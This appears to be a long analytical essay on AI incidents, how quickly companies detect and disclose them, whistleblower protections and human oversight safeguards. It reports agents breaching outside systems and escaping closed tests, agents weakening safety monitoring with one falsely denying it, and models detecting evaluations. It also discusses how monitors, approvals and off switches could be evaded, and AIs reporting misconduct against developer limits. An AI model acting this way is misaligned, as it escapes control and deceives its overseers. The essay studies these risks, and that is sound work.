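An earlier group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site to exchange messages. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet about this for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story.

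The Australian government waited longer for a warning. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government didn't learn of it until September. It therefore couldn't begin to respond until about three months after the breach. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

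Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic itself judged that the models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that Meta had also disclosed a similar case. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. One company's disclosure may have encouraged others to search their own records, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

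METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' investigations.

The last of these disclosures is the most troubling for anyone who relies on early warnings. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. ABC News reported that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. People notice most other failures through monitoring, so weakening it could delay the response to all of them. But OpenAI did find out, so at least one other check was still working.

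### Stopping sooner

OpenAI could have detected the July attack with tools it already had. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the system-level guardrails in its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had switched off such protections for the test, which was meant to measure how well the models could hack. It has since tightened its monitoring, and CyberScoop reported that staff will receive alerts about problems within 30 minutes.

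OpenAI has shown that it can pause work over safety. In August it announced a two-week pause in parts of its development work, which Fortune (2026) called its first for that reason. The company said that its new protections weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had separately rated an unreleased model a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy committed it to pausing development at that rating. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for later cases, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

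Committing to a threshold in advance can shorten the second stage of a response, because people do some of the arguing before an emergency.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October, after the discovery that a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause is the best evidence that the company learned something, because in May people saw models reach the internet and raised no alarm.

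The company has also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, the agents could take only one or two more actions in that time. This is an improvement, but it shortens only the last stage of the response. If people took 10 days to notice a danger, 14 days to agree about it and an hour to shut the system down, cutting the hour to 35 seconds would shorten the whole response by less than 0.2 percent. In June, a faster switch would not have helped, because OpenAI's staff had decided not to use the one they had.

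### Early failures or clumsy ones

These events support two different conclusions. The encouraging one is that the failures came while AI was too weak to do irreversible damage, people found them, and companies changed their behaviour. This gives people some of the practice Yudkowsky thinks they won't get with a superintelligence.

The other conclusion is that people found only the clumsy failures. OpenAI described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on solving their test. They weren't trying especially hard to stay hidden, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An AI that understood that discovery would ruin its plans would have good reason to hide its activity more carefully.

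The record can't settle this by itself, because it includes only the incidents that people detected. Suppose AI agents cause 40 serious incidents in a year, half of them clumsy and half careful, and people detect 90 percent of the clumsy ones but only 10 percent of the careful ones. The record would then list 18 clumsy incidents and 2 careful ones, so 90 percent of incidents would appear to be clumsy when only half were. OpenAI's monitoring did have gaps at the time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in it during a three-week exercise, and that METR hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs.

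The encouraging conclusion seems right about what happens after people recognise a danger. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face recognised the danger, they responded within days, and OpenAI made real sacrifices. The conclusion is much weaker for the earlier stages. Recognising the danger took weeks even though the signs were visible, and telling the people affected sometimes took months. A response like that could be fast enough with two years of warning, but not with three weeks. If an AI hid its intentions until it was ready, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, there might be no warning at all.

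### How fast the warning period could shrink

How much warning people get depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Suppose that, at the pace of a few years ago, it would take two years to get from the first clear signs of danger to the point of no return, and that people need 15 months to respond. They would have nine months to spare. If AI improves twice as fast, the two years become one, and people who still need 15 months will be three months too late.

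Such a doubling may already have happened at Anthropic, according to METR's latest estimates. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

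METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If so, the speed-up might lead to better AI, which would increase it further. But METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The reason is understandable, but the redactions make agreement slower. A legislator who doubts the estimate has to trust METR's judgement or wait for better evidence, which leaves less time to act.

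People can disagree for a long time about whether a warning threshold has been met, even when it is a number chosen in advance. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has made progress about twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, when those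 models were almost four months old, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

### If the speed-up compounds

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why a doubling of progress implies a much larger change for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment. She noted that progress depends on computing power as well as on better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers in turn need computing power for experiments. If their labour $L$ and their experimental computing power $C$ matter equally, the rate of improvement in algorithms is proportional to

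$$\sqrt{L \times C}.$$

If $C$ stays the same, doubling the speed at which algorithms improve takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She raised her estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12.

Cotra compared this to researchers who experience ten days for every day that passes outside. If a regulator took a month to answer their question, they would wait ten months for the reply. The comparison resembles Aguirre's slow chief executive, but uses present-day researchers instead of a superintelligence.

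If the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away, Cotra wrote. A simpler calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose that a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months, and that each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before. The time for all of them together is

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \cdots = 12 \text{ months}.$$

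The 12-month result depends on the later steps becoming almost instantaneous. If every step needed a training run of at least three months, ten years' worth of progress would take 33 months. So the length of the warning period depends heavily on whether something sets a minimum time for each step. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted its analysis of various bottlenecks.

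The speed-up could also be a one-time change. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress had already roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's rate of progress then doubled in late 2025. If the same technique reached Anthropic later, the warning period has halved once and needn't keep shrinking. This explanation fits the public scores, but it is harder to tell whether it fits METR's conclusion about AI's contribution, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for that conclusion.

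### Alarms that disagree

Another measure, pretraining loss, shows a much sharper change. It indicates how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models in November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

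There are less dramatic explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from a backlog of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the pace should fall when the backlog runs out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted using only a small amount of test data.

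Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two broader indices of ability show no matching break in the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, that models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs.

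This matters because proposals for pacing AI development would require people to agree on an alarm in advance. An alarm tied to pretraining loss would have gone off early in 2026, while one tied to either index might not have. Waiting for clearer measurements may not help. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

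### Abilities and their effects

Christiano, a safety researcher, thinks people can learn from failures before the first critical try, but he doesn't expect them to have long. In November 2026, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Three years would be enough for the kind of response OpenAI made in September but might not be enough for an international agreement, especially if governments wait for clear signs of danger before negotiating.

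People may have longer to act if AI's impact is limited by how fast people and organisations change, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue. If an AI can do irreversible harm only after people have connected it to power grids, banks and armies, then the slower they do so, the longer the warning period. On this view, METR's estimates of how fast AI is improving in the laboratory may be a poor guide to how fast the danger outside it is growing.

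The Hugging Face attack does not fit this argument well. According to OpenAI, one of the models involved was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The prototype affected another company without any customer adopting it or any organisation changing its practices. Slow adoption protects people from harms that depend on adoption, such as an AI misusing authority that people have gradually given it, but it gives little protection against an AI that gets out during testing.

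Organisations that are slow to adopt AI also take longer to install safeguards, so their slowness helps only when it delays the danger more than it delays the safeguards. For example, a hospital that takes five years to let an AI schedule its operations may also take years to replace an insecure computer system.

### What to look for in the next incidents

The intervals between events would be more informative than the number of incidents. If companies are learning, the time from the first sign to a decision should shrink from the six weeks it took between May and July towards a few days, and affected governments should also hear within days. People inside the companies should discover most incidents before outsiders do, and searches of old records should turn up fewer surprises over time.

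The opposite pattern would support the view that people are finding only the clumsy failures. More incidents would surface months late, often through journalists or victims, and investigators would keep raising their estimates of how many agents were involved, as they did when one or two became about 700. Signs of concealment would be particularly strong evidence. The agent that falsely denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring is a small example, although making a false statement afterwards isn't the same as planning to avoid discovery.

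Independent investigations could help to estimate how many incidents nobody has found. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a company's log contains 40 incidents, and outside investigators searching separately find 20, of which 16 were already in the log. The estimated total is

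$$\frac{40 \times 20}{16} = 50.$$

If only 4 of the 20 were in the log, the estimate would be 200. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every incident is about equally easy to find. If both searches tend to miss carefully hidden incidents, the estimate will be too low, so it is more useful for revealing a problem than for ruling one out.

A long period without reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean AI was behaving well or had become better at hiding. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by staging break-ins without telling the staff who monitor their systems. If the staff caught 19 out of 20, a year without reported incidents would be fairly good news, but if they caught only 5, it would mean very little. People can stage only the kinds of break-in they can think of, though, and a superintelligence might use a different kind.

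## What whistleblowers and other people in the chain of oversight can do

In May 2026, OpenAI staff saw models reach the open internet from a closed test, and nothing came of it. For a whistleblower to prevent harm, six things have to go right:

1. someone sees the danger;
2. they understand how serious it is;
3. they dare to report it;
4. the report reaches somebody with the power to respond;
5. that person or agency acts;
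6. the action works.

These steps form a chain, and one broken link is enough to break it. If each link holds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds with probability

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26,$$

or 26 percent of the time. Making one link perfect would raise that only to 33 percent. But if one link holds just 20 percent of the time and the other five hold 80 percent, the chain holds less than 7 percent of the time. Perfecting any one of the five good links would then bring it to about 8 percent, while raising the bad one to 80 percent would quadruple it.

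Extra witnesses strengthen only the early links in the chain of oversight. Suppose five employees each have an independent 51 percent chance of seeing a danger, understanding it and daring to report it. At least one of them will report it 97 percent of the time. But if they all use the same channel to the same agency, the last three links are no stronger than before, and the whole chain still works only about half the time.

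Figures on financial fraud give some idea of how much insiders matter, though nobody has comparable figures for AI. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, according to ACFE's *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), nearly three times as many as the next most common method. CFO Brew reported that 55 percent of the tips came from employees, who therefore exposed about 24 percent of all the frauds.

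But the typical fraud had run for 12 months before anyone detected it. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* adds that a third lasted less than six months and 5 percent lasted more than five years. These figures exclude frauds that nobody found. Unlike most embezzlers, an AI project might also become much more capable while colleagues hesitate.

### Reporting a company and reporting a superintelligence

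An employee might report that managers had falsified a safety test, skipped a review or hidden a break-in. The people with a reason to block that report are managers and lawyers, who are no more intelligent than the regulators and judges who would handle it. The prediction that a superintelligence could defeat every human safeguard therefore barely applies to such reports, which can lead to a fine, a delay or a ban before a dangerous system exists.

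If someone reports that a superintelligence is already working against people, the AI might control the records that would prove it, the messages that would carry the report and the computers that the authorities would use to respond. Even if the first five links held, the sixth would fail against an AI that already had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

The AI 2027 scenario includes a leak that falls between these two cases. OpenBrain's safety researchers find inconclusive evidence that Agent-4, an AI better than any person at AI research, is misaligned. A whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the US government sets up a committee to oversee the company, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario's two endings follow from that decision, so the same leak precedes both the ending in which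 humanity survives and the one in which it goes extinct.

The leak mattered because Agent-4 was still running on computers that OpenBrain's staff could restrict. Years later, when Consensus-1 was running the world, a leak with far better evidence would have achieved nothing. People who report early have weak evidence, but strong remedies are still available to them, and those remedies may be gone by the time anyone has proof. The scenario shows why a law that requires whistleblowers to be nearly certain could defeat its own purpose, though it can't show how often a leak would work.

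### People who have already spoken up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that scenario, had been in a similar position. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after media coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. William Saunders, who also left OpenAI that year, told a Senate hearing that departing staff could not even reveal that they had signed such an agreement, according to San Francisco Public Press.

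Both men were among the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet illegal.

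Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 reached far more people: more than 100 million overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Fortune (2026) also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

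Coxon was giving a warning, not exposing a secret. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he feared the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in oversight later. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up money makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

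Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his warning the next day and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, but no such ban has yet become law.

Joe Benton, a former manager on Anthropic's safety staff, explained on 11 September why he had left the company about two weeks earlier. He wrote that a company could "lose control of its systems, without the public ever knowing", according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026). People outside a company must know about a loss of control before they can respond to it, which explains why he wanted to inform the public from outside.

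A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers wrote in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that nearly all of them had tried an official channel and failed before going public. The whistleblowing policy that OpenAI published in October 2024 sent reports through its legal team. An employee might reasonably doubt that this team would act on a report, since it would also have to defend the company.

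### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American state law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. Companies may not punish any employee for reporting that the company is breaking any law, including SB 53. The law also gives developers of the most powerful models new duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An engineer who learns that the company has hidden such an incident can therefore report it with legal protection.

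Stricter conditions apply when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law. The employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the first condition might cover most people whose work relates to safety, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide which.

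Critics think SB 53 leaves out too many people. San Francisco Public Press found that amendments in the last weeks before it passed removed contractors, board members and thousands of ordinary staff from the definition of a whistleblower. Contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, which often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. American laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower definition. He argued that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly against companies, and that companies also wanted to keep their trade secrets.

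The newspaper's description is somewhat too bleak. It suggests that hardly anyone outside a safety role has protection, but LawAI concludes that every employee can report violations. The critics are still right that an engineer outside the safety team who thinks a model could soon escape control may have no protection if the company has broken no rule, and this is the most important case here.

The 50-person threshold isn't much of an obstacle for anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate, since they fear far more than 50 deaths. But the law also requires a "specific and substantial danger", which is harder to show because a 10 percent chance of extinction at some point in the next decade is substantial but not very specific.

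SB 53 may be weakest at the fifth link. LawAI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. The public may not be able to apply pressure either, because the law exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from public records requests, according to Sidley. Benton's fear could therefore come true even if a company fully obeyed SB 53, since the state would know that the company had lost control of a system but the public might not.

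The penalty for punishing a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation. SB 53 counts a developer as large if its revenue is above $500 million a year, and a company with that revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Kokotajlo's equity was worth nearly 200 times the maximum penalty. A successful lawsuit could cost the company more, but the whistleblower has to be willing to go to court.

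SB 53 does more for reports inside a company. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell the board about reports and responses every quarter. An employee who hears nothing for a month would know to try someone else.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further, but Congress has been slow to take it up. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Neither version had become law by late August. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

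The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, and the danger wouldn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. A company that retaliated would owe double back pay, and it couldn't use a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove a phrase that protects reports of a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. A company could point to even a superficial response and argue that the whistleblower wasn't protected.

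They also found that the bill leaves out people who test models for independent organisations, because the AI company isn't their employer. It doesn't clearly cover unvested equity either, which can be a large part of a researcher's pay. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects people who warn the public directly, as Coxon did. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

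Whether state AI laws will survive is also in dispute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI regulations in court. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition argued that if Congress overrode state AI laws, employees would have no meaningful violations left to report. The federal bill wouldn't fill this gap by itself, because it protects only reports of violations of federal law, and Congress has passed few laws specifically about AI.

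A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report possible breaches of EU law in any industry. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and explicit protections under the AI Act began in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. Whistleblowers can therefore report to an office that specializes in AI, which California's system lacks. But because the directive is about breaches of law, it may not help someone who reports a new danger that no rule covers.

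Even good laws leave employees uncertain. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argued that the difficulty of proving retaliation in a case like this is a warning to everyone still at the company. Under the federal bill, an employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. Gitau and colleagues would go further and have the law presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer could show otherwise.

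### What changes as AI grows more capable

The first link weakens as AI takes over research. An engineer who relies on an AI's summary of a test knows only what the AI included, and may miss odd results that the test's writer would recognize. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on AI systems that report misconduct, warns that employees may lose the firsthand knowledge they need to notice a stolen file or a broken safety rule.

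AI may also replace employees who could blow the whistle. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Leaders who replaced these people with loyal AIs would no longer need their consent, and could develop weapons without any staff who might expose the work. Similarly, company managers who want to skip a safety test need engineers willing to skip it, unless an AI does the engineers' work.

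The number of people who know about something affects the chance of a report more than one might expect. Suppose that each of them has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. If $n$ people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

That is over 99 percent with 500 people, 18 percent with 20, and about 5 percent with 5. Anonymity is also less useful in a smaller group, because managers may well guess which of 5 people sent a report.

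Forethought suggests replacing some of the lost human refusals by designing AIs to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone hide secret loyalties in other AIs. This might stop a corrupt executive. It gives less protection against a misaligned AI, because its designers have already failed to give it the aims they intended.

Employees may also find it harder to understand what they see. Coxon told Mills that models detecting when people are testing them is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that does well on a test may be safe, or may have behaved well only because it detected the test. An employee who suspects the second may have trouble showing that the suspicion is reasonable, as the law requires. The courage to report depends less on how capable AI is, and better laws can help most there. But employees will find it harder to risk their careers over evidence that even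 their colleagues can't interpret.

The fourth link depends on how people send complaints. ACFE found that people used web forms for 46 percent of fraud tips, email for 34 percent and the telephone for 23 percent. All of these can pass through software, and AI agents at some companies already read internal messages. A misaligned AI with that access could learn of a complaint before the recipient did. Companies and regulators could reduce this risk by also letting employees report to a named person face to face. This is cheap, but it protects only the message, and the recipient may still need computers to check whether the complaint is true.

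Investigators will also have less time. An attack as short as the main one on Hugging Face, which lasted less than a week, would end well before California's 15-day limit for reporting an incident. A board that hears about complaints every quarter could learn of one almost three months late. These intervals suit a company whose products change a few times a year, but if AI speeds up research as much as Cotra thinks it might, a company could do years' worth of research in a quarter.

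Moderate damage to several links adds up quickly. Suppose that the chance of seeing the danger falls from 80 percent to 50, the chance of reaching a recipient to 60, and the chance that the recipient acts in time to 40, while the other three links stay at 80. The chain then holds

$$0.8^3 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \approx 0.06,$$

or 6 percent of the time instead of 26. These numbers are invented, but they show how whistleblowing could lose most of its value well before superintelligence, without any one link failing completely.

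### Inspectors, approvals and off switches

Other human-involved safeguards have similar chains, though each of them avoids some of the links that a whistleblower needs.

An inspector inside a company looks for problems on purpose, so finding them doesn't depend on luck. Reporting them is part of the job, so it takes less courage than it would for an employee who risks being fired, and someone is already expecting the report. These are good reasons to support giving evaluators employee-like access, as Amodei does. But inspectors would need courage too if the company chose them and could dismiss them. Outside inspectors may also understand less than the staff do. And like everyone else, inspectors would see only the evidence that a superintelligence had failed to hide or falsify.

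An AI can carry on if a potential whistleblower notices nothing or stays silent, but when an action requires human approval, the AI has to wait until someone approves it. This requirement can therefore protect people even when nobody suspects anything, and it gives them some control over how fast the AI acts.

Having people approve every request an AI makes takes a lot of their time. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 requests a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. One reviewer can check 240 requests in eight hours, so the company needs 42 reviewers. If the AI makes ten times as many requests, the company needs 417. Most companies would rather approve requests in batches or review only the important ones, which requires some way to decide which ones are important. Reviewers could also approve a hundred harmless-looking steps without seeing that together they were dangerous. An AI that is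 better than people at persuasion might also convince reviewers to approve requests they should reject.

An emergency shutdown makes the last two links faster, because it needs no investigation or court order. But it is no use if people don't see a need for it, and OpenAI's staff didn't in June 2026. The shutdown switch also can't stop a copy of the AI running on machines that the switch doesn't control.

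People could combine the advantages of approval and shutdown by making a system stop unless two of them renewed its permission every morning. If they hesitated, the system would pause instead of running for another day. This rule would suit a research project better than a hospital or a power grid, where an unplanned stop could kill people. It would also be hard to keep up once an economy depended on the AI, because every pause would be costly and reviewers would soon renew permission without thinking.

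All of these safeguards could help control an AI that is only somewhat more capable than its overseers. None gives much reason for confidence against a superintelligence that is already free to act. Approval comes closest, because the AI would have to persuade or get around the people whose permission it needed. A physical barrier that really requires their permission would make that harder.

### AI systems that report misconduct

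If AIs do most of the work, they may be the only ones able to see what is going wrong. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies create a channel for reporting misconduct for the AIs they already use for research and monitoring, and train them to use it. In one of its examples, an AI improving training software notices that an outside account has access to unreleased models, and finds that its own user granted the access and switched off the alerts. Telling the user would warn the culprit, so the AI reports the evidence through the company's channel.

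Having AIs report wrongdoing would repair several links in the chain of oversight. AIs can read far more records than people can, they don't lose careers or equity by speaking up, and their numbers would grow as the number of human witnesses fell. Anthropic has already found that its model Claude 4.7 Opus occasionally reported wrongdoing in tests where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. The company called this unintended behaviour and advised against giving such models powerful tools in settings where they might see what looks like evidence of serious wrongdoing.

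False reports are the most immediate problem. Suppose a company's AIs examine a million pieces of work a month, and ten involve real misconduct. If the AIs report nine of those ten, but also wrongly report one in every thousand of the rest, the share of reports that are genuine is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 1000} \approx 0.9\%.$$

The people who read the reports would soon stop taking them seriously, which would also hurt human whistleblowers who used the same channel. If the AIs investigated further before reporting and made only one false report per 100,000 pieces of work, they would file about ten false reports a month alongside the nine genuine ones, and a small team could easily check them all. *AIs as Whistleblowers* gives an example in which an AI sees that somebody has removed three safety tests, looks up the history, finds that two senior engineers approved better replacements, and files no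 report.

It is harder to know whether people could trust an AI that reports misconduct. An AI investigating its own user would need to keep notes where the user couldn't read them. The essay concedes that a misaligned AI could use the same private space for scheming, and recommends that monitors still be able to see it. People could also plant false evidence to ruin a colleague. A misaligned AI might plant evidence against an engineer who was about to restrict it, or say nothing about misconduct by other copies of itself. If the AI that reports and the AI that misbehaves are the same model, both could fail for the same reason.

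The essay predicts that AI whistleblowers will at first be most useful against human wrongdoing, because people can inspect and correct a misaligned AI directly. That seems too optimistic, since people can correct an AI only once they know something is wrong with it. When an OpenAI agent weakened the company's monitoring and denied it, a truthful report from another AI might well have helped.

Companies may not want a system that could report them to a regulator, so the essay suggests that governments might have to require one. The essay leaves open what an AI should do if the company's channel has failed and no official one exists. An AI that contacted the police without permission might expose a crime, but it would also be overriding its developers' limits because it thought it knew better. That is close to the behaviour the other safeguards are meant to prevent. An official outside channel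 would make this dilemma less common.

People can benefit from an AI's reports without trusting it, as long as they can check what it says. If it claims that an outside account has access to unreleased models, an engineer can look at the list of accounts. People can conclude much less from its silence, because an untrustworthy AI would be silent about the things they most needed to know. If a superintelligence accused another one of a plot too complicated for any person to follow, people would have to choose which AI to believe without being able to check either one's claims.
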